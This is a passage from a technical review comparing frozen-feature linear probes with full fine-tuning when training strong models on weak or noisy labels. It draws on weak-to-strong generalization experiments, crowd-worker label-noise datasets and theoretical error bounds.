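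Filtering had limited room to help. If 20% of the weak labels are wrong and a filter removes a tenth of the examples, 11% of the remaining labels are still wrong even if every removed label was wrong. If only half of the removed labels were wrong, the figure is 17%. The probe also disagrees with the supervisor where the probe is mistaken, so filtering can remove correct labels on difficult examples, which may be the most useful for training the student.

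These results count against probes, but they do not show how probes compare with full fine-tuning, because the EleutherAI students were trained with low-rank adaptation. Unlike the probes, the students also used a confidence loss by default. This probably made little difference. Students trained with the confidence loss beat those trained with plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the result was not statistically significant.

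EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, in which case no filter could add much. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for larger models. OpenAI's confidence loss, for instance, had little effect at about this scale but a large one when the student was much bigger than its supervisor.

### How the probe is trained

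A fair comparison with fine-tuning requires a good probe. In *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) show that probes on the same frozen features can differ by several points. Their student was CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, and their supervisors were smaller image classifiers. The task was to recognise 345 kinds of object in six styles of image, with a separate supervisor and student for each style. The clip-art student had about 27 weakly labelled images per kind of object.

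| Accuracy (%) | Average of six styles | Photographs | Infographics | Quick drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 58.5 | 85.1 | 31.7 | 46.7 |
| Probe, cross-entropy | 57.7 | 82.7 | 30.6 | 45.6 |
| Probe, distillation loss | 61.1 | 83.7 | 35.8 | 48.2 |
| Prototypes | 64.7 | 85.4 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| Ceiling | 66.5 | 85.3 | 50.8 | 49.9 |

The probe did worse than its supervisor in five of the six styles with cross-entropy, the usual loss for single-category labels. It did better than its supervisor in five of the six with a distillation loss, which trains it to match the supervisor's probabilities for every category. These probabilities include how plausible the categories other than the most likely one are, which single-category labels omit.

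Li and colleagues' prototype method also leaves CLIP's image features frozen. Each category has one trainable vector, its prototype, and the model picks the category whose prototype is closest in direction to the image's features. This amounts to a linear head on features scaled to equal length. The prototypes start from CLIP's text features for phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so the head can classify images before it is trained on any weak labels.

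On average, the prototypes were 3.7 points more accurate than the better probe. The starting point probably explains much of the gap, although the scaling differs too. The advantage was largest on infographics and disappeared on quick drawings, which CLIP classifies poorly without training, so the text features would have given the prototypes a worse start there. The two-dimensional example of feature distortion also showed that a good initial head can matter as much as the choice of which weights to train.

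The probe's accuracy depended only weakly on the supervisor. On clip art, Li and colleagues compared five supervisors with accuracies from 51.3% to 69.5%. The probe with the distillation loss reached 65.9% with the worst supervisor and 71.5% with the best, so an 18-point gap between supervisors shrank to less than six points between probes. Many of the worst supervisor's errors evidently did not carry over to the probe.

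All methods in this study share the same ceiling, so PGR and accuracy rank them identically. PGR can still be misleading when the supervisor and the ceiling are close in accuracy. On photographs they were only 0.24 points apart, so the probe with the distillation loss, which was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor, had a PGR of −6.

The study by Li and colleagues suggests that an experiment with a single, plainly trained probe may underestimate what frozen features can do. They did not fine-tune CLIP's image features, so the study doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would have beaten the prototypes.

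### How fine-tuned students have done since

Other recent studies have the opposite gap, because they fine-tune their students but train no probes on the same labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) report accuracies that future probe results could be compared with. They fine-tuned Qwen-14B on at most 10,000 weak labels per task, from either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. The tasks include SciQ (science knowledge), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (common-sense reading comprehension).

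| Task | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned student (%) | Fine-tuned ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 93.4 |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 89.9 |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9 | 80.9 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 89.7 |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1 | 81.4 | 89.7 |

Fine-tuning left a lot of room for improvement, most of all on BoolQ with GPT-2's labels, where the student gained one point out of a possible 25. A probe would need only 66% accuracy to beat fine-tuning there. Whether it could reach that depends on how well Qwen-14B's frozen features separate right answers from wrong ones, which these figures don't measure.

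The choice of loss mattered here, as it did for CLIP's probes. Lang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-14B on GPT-2's SciQ labels with six different losses, and its accuracy ranged from 74.0% to 82.2%. That 8.2-point range is nearly as wide as the ten-point gap between probing and fine-tuning in OpenAI's experiment with correct labels, so tuning the loss for only one method could put either method ahead. In the same setting, Lang and colleagues' method reached 83.3% by training the student on its own answers to questions it could probably get right. Training the student to identify those questions required correct labels from another dataset.

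Goel and colleagues followed EleutherAI's setup with 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. They fine-tuned the students to test whether similarity between a supervisor and its student predicts the gain, a question that doesn't require a probe.

Xue and colleagues tested both methods, but on different models. They fine-tuned all of Qwen-7B in one experiment and trained only a head in two others, one on the molecular model MolBERT with 150 supervisors and one on the text-embedding model NV-Embed-v2 with 22. In all three experiments, the students made larger errors when their features could express more of what the supervisor was unable to learn. This property of pretrained features therefore helps predict the results of both methods, but it doesn't predict which method would do better on a given model.

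A study of pretraining gives some indirect evidence about when a probe might match full fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues ran weak-to-strong experiments on hundreds of intermediate pretraining checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Only students from later checkpoints beat their supervisors, and the gains were larger in checkpoints that represented high-level concepts more linearly. A probe should also do best on those checkpoints, so the two methods may succeed on much the same models. However, both the gains and the linearity increase during pretraining, so the correlation could simply reflect that later models are better overall.

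### A case where probes won

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) compares probes with low-rank adaptation and full fine-tuning on Google's Gemma 2 models, using the same 5,000 labelled examples for each method. Logistic-regression probes beat both kinds of fine-tuning at every model size on judging text quality and on common-sense reasoning.

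The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning adjusts orders of magnitude more weights and so probably needs many more labels. This is plausible, but 5,000 examples is not small by the standard of the image experiments that Kumar and colleagues cite, in which full fine-tuning won once there were more than 30 examples per class. The text-quality results suggest that something else went wrong, because the fine-tuned models did much worse there than even probes fitted without labels. Fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained features as those probes, so it either damaged useful features or failed to learn how to use them. A poorly chosen learning rate could cause either.

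The text-quality labels came from human raters, and none of these labels came from a weaker model. For text quality, the researchers scored the models by how well they matched the raters' judgements on other examples. Learning the raters' mistakes would therefore have improved a model's score, so the probes' better scores are not evidence that they copy fewer mistakes.

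## How the kind of supervisor error changes the result

A probe can gain more by filtering out the supervisor's errors when a fully fine-tuned student would copy more of them. Burns and colleagues measured this copying in their fine-tuned students. They also replaced the supervisor's natural mistakes with the same number of artificial ones, and the results changed a great deal.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

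On the ChatGPT preference data, the students trained on each example only once. Accuracy usually rose throughout training for students only a little larger than their supervisor, but for much larger students it often rose at first and then began to fall well before training ended. The students were probably learning patterns in the supervisor's errors that also applied to new inputs, since a single pass makes memorising individual examples an unlikely cause. Accuracy rose and fell in a similar way in the simulations by Oh and colleagues.

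To estimate the damage, Burns and colleagues stopped training at the step where the student did best on correct labels, which a developer without correct labels couldn't do. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference data. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by about 15 points compared with the end of training, and by about 10 compared with a stopping point chosen using held-out weak labels. These figures are slightly too high because picking the best of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the student's true performance.

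If the ceiling is 20 points more accurate than the supervisor, 15 points of PGR amount to only 3 points of accuracy. OpenAI's probes trailed full fine-tuning by 10 points on correct labels, so preventing this late copying would not have made up for that deficit. The students may also have copied some errors from the start, which early stopping cannot undo.

The students' high agreement with their supervisors, often above the supervisors' accuracy, is another sign of copying. Agreement was high at every model size, and on chess puzzles as well as the language and preference tasks. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on examples that the supervisor got wrong. In a few settings agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, which means the student repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors.

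Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors when data are limited. Copying may not explain all of the trend, because a student close to its supervisor in size would probably fail on many of the same inputs even if it had trained on correct labels.

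### A frozen student that copies its supervisor

Burns and colleagues used an extreme case to test whether freezing the strong model is enough to stop a probe from copying its supervisor's errors, even when those errors are easy to predict. They recorded the features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computes for SciQ, a set of science questions. They trained each supervisor, a probe on only the first $k$ features, with 10,000 correct labels. The supervisor then labelled 13,000 other examples, and they used those labels to train a probe on all the features.

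This student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving zero weight to the features the supervisor lacked, and it nearly did. It was barely more accurate than the supervisor and agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

They then changed the labels but not the student:

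| Weak labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers of a probe on the first $k$ features | Barely above the supervisor's |
| Correct answers, with random flips to match that accuracy | Well above that of the labels |
| Answers of a probe on the first 300 features, with random flips | Close to that of the 300-feature probe |

Averaging explains all three results. If the two classes are labeled +1 and −1 and 30% of the labels are flipped at random, positive examples have an average label of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and negative examples average −0.4. These averages still have the right signs, so a student with enough labels learns the correct answer. More flips only increase the number of labels it needs. With 40% flipped, the averages shrink to ±0.2, and the student needs between four and five times as many labels for the same precision.

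In the last row of the table, the random flips also average out, but they leave the 300-feature probe's answer, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw something similar when they added random noise to ordinary weak labels. The students imitated their supervisors less well, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

Every student in the SciQ experiment had frozen features, so freezing alone does not stop imitation. A probe filters out the part of an error that its features cannot express, but in this experiment the features could express the whole error. Real weak supervisors have features of their own, so a probe will usually filter out some of their error. The experiment included no fine-tuned students, so it can't show whether they would have copied more.

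### The same number of errors in different places

For the fine-tuned students, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for each language dataset by flipping some of the correct labels. Each set had the same error rate as a real weak model. In one set, they flipped labels at random. In others, they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident, or the examples on which it was most confidently right.

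PGR varied widely between these sets, and so did the course of training. With a real weak model's labels, students often learned the task first and the supervisor's errors later. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students learned the errors much sooner. With randomly flipped labels, students often kept improving throughout training.

In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues ended every prompt with the supervisor's answer, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could match the supervisor's labels by reading one word. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although the students still made real gains on several tasks.

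Burns and colleagues did not repeat these tests with probes, but freezing the model would probably have had a different effect in each. The model's final activations almost certainly encode whether the prompt ended with "correct" or "incorrect". A probe could detect that with a weighted sum of the activations, so it would copy the supervisor too.

Errors on long prompts are harder for a probe to copy. The weak label equals the correct answer on short prompts and its opposite on long ones, so to copy the errors a student has to multiply the answer by a signal for length. Suppose the frozen features include the answer and the length but not their product, the longest fifth of the prompts have wrong labels, and length is unrelated to the answer. The best probe then predicts 0.6 times the correct answer, which always has the right sign. These errors affect the probe as random flips would, while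 a fine-tuned student can build the product and learn them. A large model's features might already contain something close to that product, and the probe would then copy some of the errors too.

### Which errors freezing can remove

Whether freezing helps therefore depends on the supervisor's errors. The student may be able to predict them from a weighted sum of its existing features, may have to build new features to predict them, or may be unable to predict them at all. The table below compares the outcomes for a supervisor that is right 80% of the time. It assumes unlimited labels, frozen features that include the correct answer, and a flexible student that trains until it has learned every predictable pattern in the labels.

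| The supervisor's errors | Example | Probe | Flexible student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in the frozen features | Supervisor follows a cue that is right 80% of the time and is one of the features | 80% | 80% |
| Learnable only with new features | Supervisor is wrong on the longest fifth of prompts | 100% | 80% |
| Not learnable | Supervisor is wrong on a random fifth of prompts | 100% | 100% |

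Freezing the strong model's features changes the result only for errors that the student would need new features to copy. The linear probe and the fully fine-tuned model both copy linear errors, and collecting more labels does not prevent this. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) makes the same point about students in general, arguing that one that learns to match a biased teacher can keep the teacher's error even with abundant data. With enough labels, neither student copies random errors.

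The probes' perfect scores depend on the correct answer being linear in the frozen features, and it often isn't. Fine-tuning can learn new features, which lets it fit parts of the task that a probe misses, but also supervisor errors that a probe can't fit. A probe does better when learning those errors reduces accuracy more than missing those parts of the task.

Real supervisors probably make a mixture of all these errors. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reports how often a fine-tuned model's errors coincided with its supervisor's. A large language model marked the names in the training texts and gave each a type, such as person or place, and XLM-RoBERTa, a much smaller model, learned from these labels. When XLM-RoBERTa missed a name or marked only part of it, the language model had also made an error at that spot about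 80% of the time. The share was 63% when XLM-RoBERTa marked a name where there was none, and 55% when it gave a name the wrong type. Not all of this overlap is copying, because some names are hard for any model, and the student here was weaker than its supervisor. The differences still suggest that fine-tuning passes on some kinds of error more than others.

As earlier examples showed, a developer can't tell from a supervisor's accuracy or its labels which kinds of error it makes. Li and Cai describe two cases in which a developer without correct labels would see the same data, yet the probe beats its supervisor in only one. They prove that any rule for telling the cases apart without correct labels must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Some correct labels would be enough to tell them apart, because the probe's gain depends on the correct labels only through one average, the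 mean product of the correct label and the part of the weak label that the probe did not fit.

### Errors tied to minority groups

Whether a probe can express an error also depends on the inputs it trains on. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) studies supervisors that rely partly on cues other than the object they are meant to recognise. For example, cows in photographs usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. Animals against an unusual background form a minority group, and a model that has learned to use the background will do worse on them.

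Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority group's share of the supervisor's own training data, $\eta_u$ its share of the weakly labelled data, and $\eta_t$ its share of the test data. In the theory, both models have features that can express the correct answer, so all of the supervisor's error comes from noise in its training labels. If the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and weak labels are plentiful, then, up to a common factor,

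$$\text{supervisor's error} = p + (\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 m, \qquad \text{student's error} = 1 + (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2 m.$$

Here $p$ is one plus the number of background directions in the supervisor's features, and $m$ measures how far apart the two groups are in those features.

Suppose $p = 2$, $m = 25$, the supervisor was trained on data with a 40% minority share, and the test data are balanced. The supervisor's error is then 2.25. The student's error is 1 if the weakly labelled data also have a 40% minority share, but 3.25, higher than the supervisor's, if they have a 10% share. The formula applies when weak labels are already plentiful, so collecting more would not help.

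The mismatch does harm because the supervisor's weights for the animal and the background are both slightly wrong. These errors partly cancel on average over the mix of images the supervisor trained on, but not over a different mix. A student that represents the background differently cannot reproduce the background part of the error, so it learns the rest as if it were a fact about the animal. The student's features mostly filter out the supervisor's error on one set of images, but on another the error becomes linear in those features.

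Liu and colleagues tested this on four datasets with five pretrained image models, which gave ten supervisor-student pairs. They froze every model and trained only the classification heads, so all of their students were probes. The minority group made up at most 5% of the images in the original training sets. When the supervisors' training data and the weakly labelled data both had this imbalance, the students' average gain was positive on all four datasets. Balancing only the weakly labelled data reduced the gain in seven to nine of the ten pairs, depending on the dataset. When the supervisors had trained on balanced data, adding minority examples to the weakly labelled set increased the gain in most pairs.

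Their remedy needs no information about which images belong to which group. After ordinary training on the weak labels, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on those. The retraining uses the generalised cross-entropy loss,

$$\frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the student gives to the weak label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, which grows without limit when the student confidently rejects a label. For larger $q$ the loss cannot exceed $1/q$, so a wrong label has less influence.

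Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4% on a dataset of faces to 12% on ImageNet-9, which contains images of objects with altered backgrounds. When the supervisor's data were unbalanced and the student's balanced, the choice of examples mattered more than the loss function. Keeping all the examples lowered accuracy by three to five points, while using ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by one point or less. In that setting, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group, so selecting them made the student's data more like the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues had selected examples by the supervisor's confidence instead, which helped only when the weak labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy.

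Liu and colleagues' results show that this kind of error can harm a probe, but not whether it would harm a fully fine-tuned model more. A fine-tuned student could learn to represent the background as its supervisor does, and then directly copy how the supervisor uses it.

### Students that end up worse than they started

A student can beat its supervisor and still be worse than it was before training. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) argues that weak-to-strong generalization has happened only if the student also improves on its performance before training.

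In one experiment, small models such as Falcon-7B answered questions in the style of a pirate, often with false facts, and GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini were fine-tuned on the answers. GPT-4o then graded the fine-tuned students on new questions. The students had picked up the style, but the content of their answers was substantially worse than before fine-tuning, and weaker supervisors caused larger drops. The training set contained only 100 questions, so the students can hardly have learned which facts their supervisors got wrong. They more likely learned to answer less carefully in general. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on weaker models' solutions to math problems often lowered its accuracy too.

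Another of their experiments separates the effect of the errors from that of fine-tuning itself. GPT-4o wrote short biographies of 52 famous women and then a second version with factual errors. Somerstep and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each student on the faulty biographies. They trained another copy on the same biographies after asking the student model to improve them. GPT-4o graded the accuracy of new biographies out of ten:

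| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8.97 | 8.76 |
| Fine-tuned on faulty biographies | 7.80 | 6.81 |
| Fine-tuned on improved biographies | 9.03 | 8.77 |

The last row shows that the errors caused the drop, since fine-tuning on the improved text did no harm. But the test questions covered the same 52 women as the training set, so the students may just have repeated false facts they had memorised.

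Somerstep and colleagues also prove a limit for a simplified model in which the student is a linear regression. Training fits the weak labels but holds the student near its starting point with strength $\lambda$. If $b_w$ is the squared bias of the supervisor and $b_0$ that of the untrained student, then

$$\text{student's error} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\right)^2 b_w + \left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^2 b_0.$$

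If both biases equal 1, the right side is at least 0.5 for any $\lambda$ and any number of labels. As in the SciQ experiment, the supervisor's error is linear in the student's features, so the student cannot filter it out. Keeping the student close to its starting point only replaces some of the supervisor's bias with the student's own.

Somerstep and colleagues criticise the OpenAI experiments by Burns and colleagues for comparing students only with their supervisors. On chess puzzles, however, Burns and colleagues did compare students with the same models before fine-tuning, and some students of much weaker supervisors did worse than those models. On many language tasks, prompting the largest models without fine-tuning was competitive with fine-tuning when both methods used correct labels.

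A probe outputs only a label or a score, so it could not have replaced fine-tuning in the pirate or biography experiments. It also leaves the original model unchanged, so a developer can simply discard a bad probe. But a probe trained on weak labels can be less accurate than the same model answering from a prompt, and comparing only probes and fine-tuned students would not show this.

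## Probes and fine-tuning on human labelling mistakes

The supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments are usually small models, whose mistakes may not resemble people's. Image datasets relabelled by crowd workers contain real human mistakes, and their original correct labels let researchers score the students exactly. In the main comparison on such data, LP-FT beat linear probing when every label was correct, but probing usually won once a tenth or more of the labels were wrong. An earlier study found that full fine-tuning often won even when 40% or 60% of the labels were wrong, but that study used artificial errors and fine-tuned for only five passes over the data.

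### Human mistakes with an answer key

For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship. Three workers labelled each image, and individual labels were wrong about 18% of the time. Majority voting cut this to 9%. The researchers also built a "Worst" set, which uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one, and 40% of its labels are wrong. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one worker labelled each image, and 40% of the labels were wrong. Some of these are arguably not mistakes. For example, when a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

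Workers often confused trucks with cars and snakes with worms, and they mislabelled some images more often than others of the same class. To test for the second pattern, Wei and colleagues divided each class into five clusters of similar images and compared the workers' mistakes with artificial ones that had the same rates of confusion between classes. The human mistakes varied from cluster to cluster far more than chance would explain. A ResNet-34 trained on the Worst labels reached 77.7% accuracy, nine points less than with the artificial mistakes.

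The workers also made partly different mistakes. The published error rates imply that all three workers gave the same wrong label on only about 240 of the 50,000 images.

### How the ranking changes with more mistakes

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, compared probing with LP-FT on three pretrained networks. The first was a ResNet-50 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The second was a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled CIFAR images by contrastive training, which gives similar features to altered copies of the same image. The third was a small DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model also trained without labels. They used logistic regression as the probe and chose its penalty on large weights and number of training steps by cross-validation on the noisy labels, so choosing these settings required no correct labels.

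Each cell gives the accuracy of the probe, then of LP-FT, on correctly labelled test images:

| Training labels (share wrong) | ImageNet ResNet-50 | Contrastive ResNet-50 | DINOv2 (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct (0%) | 90.2 / 95.9 | 92.5 / 94.1 | 96.1 / 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10, majority vote (9%) | 89.2 / 92.0 | 91.8 / 89.1 | 94.8 / 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one worker (17%) | 88.6 / 88.6 | 91.7 / 84.5 | 94.4 / 88.0 |
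| CIFAR-10, Worst (40%) | 85.3 / 71.9 | 87.9 / 65.0 | 91.1 / 67.4 |
| CIFAR-100, correct (0%) | 71.8 / 82.3 | 69.9 / 74.4 | 83.8 / 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100, one worker (40%) | 62.9 / 63.9 | 58.0 / 54.5 | 72.5 / 64.8 |

With correct labels, LP-FT did best on every network, as it had in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10, the probe overtook it at roughly 3% wrong labels for the contrastive network, 5% for DINOv2 and 17% for the ImageNet network, assuming accuracy changes steadily between the measured points. For DINOv2, switching from correct labels to the Worst set lowered the probe's accuracy by 5 points and LP-FT's by 31.

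Treating the Worst labels as a supervisor with 59.8% accuracy, and LP-FT's 98.2% as the ceiling for both methods, gives a PGR of 0.82 for the DINOv2 probe and 0.20 for LP-FT.

On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, LP-FT still beat the probe by one point on the ImageNet network. Freezing that network hurt accuracy most on CIFAR-100, because the probe trailed LP-FT by 10.5 points when the labels were correct. The wrong labels lowered LP-FT's accuracy twice as much as the probe's, which erased most of LP-FT's lead.

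LP-FT may have done poorly partly because it trained for too long. Zhu and colleagues do not report the number of fine-tuning passes or any rule for stopping early, and a long enough run would fit the wrong labels too. Starting from DINOv2, LP-FT reached 67.4% accuracy, ten points below Wei and colleagues' ResNet-34 on the same labels, even though the ResNet-34 was trained from scratch. A shorter run or different settings would probably have done better.

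The probes copied some human mistakes as well. On a larger version of DINOv2, a probe trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels scored 99.3%. Flipping 40% of the labels at random hardly changed this, but the probe scored 95.7% with the Worst labels, which have the same error rate. With artificial errors that depended on the image, it scored 93.4% when 40% of the labels were wrong and 74.7% when 50% were. A probe can therefore learn some of these errors from frozen features, as in OpenAI's science-question experiment.

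The probe on the larger DINOv2 outperformed every method on the public CIFAR-N leaderboard except on the Worst labels, where it came second to ProMix. ProMix is designed for noisy labels and trains the whole network, and it scored 96.3%. The comparison with plain LP-FT therefore overstates the advantage of freezing the network over the best available full training. Loss functions designed for noisy labels raised the probe's score on the Worst labels by at most one point.

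### When the most common label is wrong

Zhu and colleagues also ask how accurate any method can be if it sees only noisy labels. For a task with two classes, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ truly belongs to class 1, and $\tilde\eta(x)$ the probability that its noisy label is class 1. They define the relative signal strength at $x$ as

$$\max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x)-\tfrac12}{\eta(x)-\tfrac12},\; 0\right\}.$$

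It is 1 if the noisy labels are as informative as correct ones, and 0 if the more likely noisy label is wrong.

Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs. 90% of the images are clear, and workers label them correctly 80% of the time. The other 10% show cats that look like dogs, and workers label them as cats only 30% of the time. For a clear cat, the relative signal strength is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. For a dog-like cat, the same formula gives (0.3 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.4, which is negative, so the strength is 0.

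Only 75% of the labels are correct, but a model that learns the most common label for each kind of image is 90% accurate. It corrects every mistake on the clear images but gets every dog-like cat wrong. More labels would not help, because the labels would look exactly the same if the dog-like cats were really dogs and the workers labelled them correctly 70% of the time.

The general theorem covers all tasks with $K$ classes in which the signal strength exceeds some $\kappa$ on all but a share $\epsilon$ of inputs. For any learning method trained on $n$ noisy labels, at least one such task gives

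$$\text{excess error} \;\ge\; \frac{K-1}{K}\,\epsilon + \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt n}\right),$$

where excess error is the error above that of the best possible classifier. In the example, the first term is 5%, which a method could reach by guessing at random on the dog-like cats if it knew which images they were. Ordinary training that ignores the noise comes close to this limit. Its excess error is at most about

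$$\epsilon + \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, if the model can express the best predictor of the noisy labels. $V$ measures the model's flexibility. It is moderate for a probe but enormous for a network with all its weights free, so the bound promises little for full fine-tuning on 50,000 labels. Noisier labels make $\kappa$ smaller and so increase the penalty for flexibility, which fits the change of ranking in the experiments.

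The floor applies to the hardest task, so a student can beat it on an easier one. If a probe's features cannot separate dog-like cats from other cats, the probe will label the dog-like cats as cats and score above 90%. The same probe would mislabel those images if they really showed dogs.

To estimate how often the signal is zero in the Worst set, Zhu and colleagues trained one DINOv2 probe on correct labels and another on the Worst labels, then compared their predictions. They conjecture that the share is at most 4%. The estimate is partly circular because the probes' accuracies differ by 3.5 points, so they must disagree on at least 3.5% of the images. A more direct check would be to count the images in CIFAR-10H whose most common human label is wrong. According to *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000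 test images.

### Short fine-tuning runs and cleaned labels

Ahn, Ko and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels*, compared probing with full fine-tuning directly. They used CIFAR-100 with artificial errors of several kinds, and trained probes for 20 passes over the data but fine-tuned for only five. They also tested TURN, their own combination of the two. The table gives accuracy at the end of training for two of their six networks, ViT-B/16 and the image half of CLIP:

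| Wrong labels | ViT: probe | ViT: fine-tuning | ViT: TURN | CLIP: probe | CLIP: fine-tuning | CLIP: TURN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, random | 74.7 | 77.4 | 90.5 | 69.8 | 80.2 | 83.5 |
| 90%, random | 39.5 | 49.6 | 83.3 | 35.1 | 27.5 | 72.2 |
| 40%, flipped to a set class | 57.2 | 61.5 | 87.3 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 79.3 |
| 40%, dependent on the image | 57.8 | 62.1 | 87.8 | 59.0 | 56.0 | 79.3 |

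Full fine-tuning finished with higher accuracy than the probe on all six networks when 60% of the labels were random, and when 40% were flipped to a set class. With 90% random labels, the probe was more accurate on four of the six. On a ResNet-50, the probe reached 34% accuracy and fine-tuning reached 1%, which is no better than guessing.

The short training runs probably explain much of the difference from Zhu and colleagues' results, since five passes over the data leave less time to memorise wrong labels. The probes were also easier to beat. With 90% random labels, the accuracy of ViT's probe peaked at 64.6% and then fell to 39.5%. With 768 features and 100 classes, the probe had 76,800 weights, more than the number of training images. A probe of that size can memorise wrong labels unless it is regularised.

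Switching to the generalised cross-entropy loss, which Liu and colleagues also used, helped a great deal. With this loss, the same probe ended at 80.9% and fine-tuning reached 45.4%. Probes trained with it beat fine-tuning on all six networks at 90% noise.

TURN starts with such a probe. It then calculates each training example's loss, fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses within each class, and keeps the examples that probably belong to the low-loss group. It fine-tunes the whole network on an equal number of these from each class and repeats the selection before every pass.

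Ahn and colleagues tested the method with parts removed, using ViT and 90% random labels. Plain LP-FT, with no cleaning, reached 45.9% accuracy. Cleaning without the initial probe reached 45.5%, and doing both reached 83.3%. So the probe helped mainly by identifying wrong labels before fine-tuning could learn them. EleutherAI's similar filter failed on a weak language model's labels. Random flips are easier to find than a weak model's errors because nothing in the image predicts them, so a good probe's predictions differ from them.

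Results were mixed on web photographs with naturally occurring labelling mistakes. On WebVision, the ResNet-50 probe scored 84.7% and full fine-tuning 76.4%. On Clothing1M, which has 14 types of clothing, fine-tuning scored higher on all five networks tested. Three of the probes scored only 5–7%, about as well as guessing. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the fine distinctions between types of clothing, but scores this low suggest that the probes' training may have failed.

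A later comparison in *LiLAW* (2025) favours probes more strongly. With half of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong, probing reached 74.7% accuracy and full fine-tuning 46.3%. But fine-tuning also scored six points lower with correct labels, so its settings were probably poor. At 50% noise, its accuracy had a standard deviation of almost eight points across five runs, compared with 0.1 for the probe.

### Crowd workers and weak models

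These results probably overstate how well a probe would do on a weak model's labels. Different workers make different mistakes, so a student can average many of them out across similar images. A weak model, however, always gives the same answer for the same input, so on every input where it errs, its most likely label is wrong and the relative signal strength is zero. If it is wrong on 20% of inputs in a two-class task, the floor is 10%, and the guarantee for ordinary training is no better than the supervisor's 20%. A student can still do much better if it filters out the supervisor's errors.

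CIFAR-10 also suits probes because good pretrained features already separate its classes almost perfectly. With correct labels, freezing the small DINOv2 lowered its score by two points, whereas OpenAI's probes lost ten on language tasks. Robustness to wrong labels seems to depend on this separation too. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested frozen DINOv2 features on ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion images. Randomly flipping 40% of the labels lowered the score from 66.0 to 51.9, even with a method that filters out suspect labels. On CIFAR-10, the same share of random flips lowered the score of a plain probe on the larger DINOv2 by less than a fifth of a point.

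For language models, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that low-rank adaptation and similar methods generally withstand 20–60% wrong labels better than full fine-tuning. The suggested reason is their lower capacity to memorise. That would favour restricting which weights can change, but it doesn't show that a developer should freeze all the features.

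## What the features contain before and after weak-label training

A probe can be a student, which learns from weak labels and then classifies new examples. Researchers can also use a probe to test what a model's features contain. If they train it on correct labels and it does well on other examples, then a weighted sum of the features usually gives the right answer. This test helps to find the source of a weakly supervised student's mistakes. The student's features may lack the information needed for the right answer, or the head may give that information the wrong weight.

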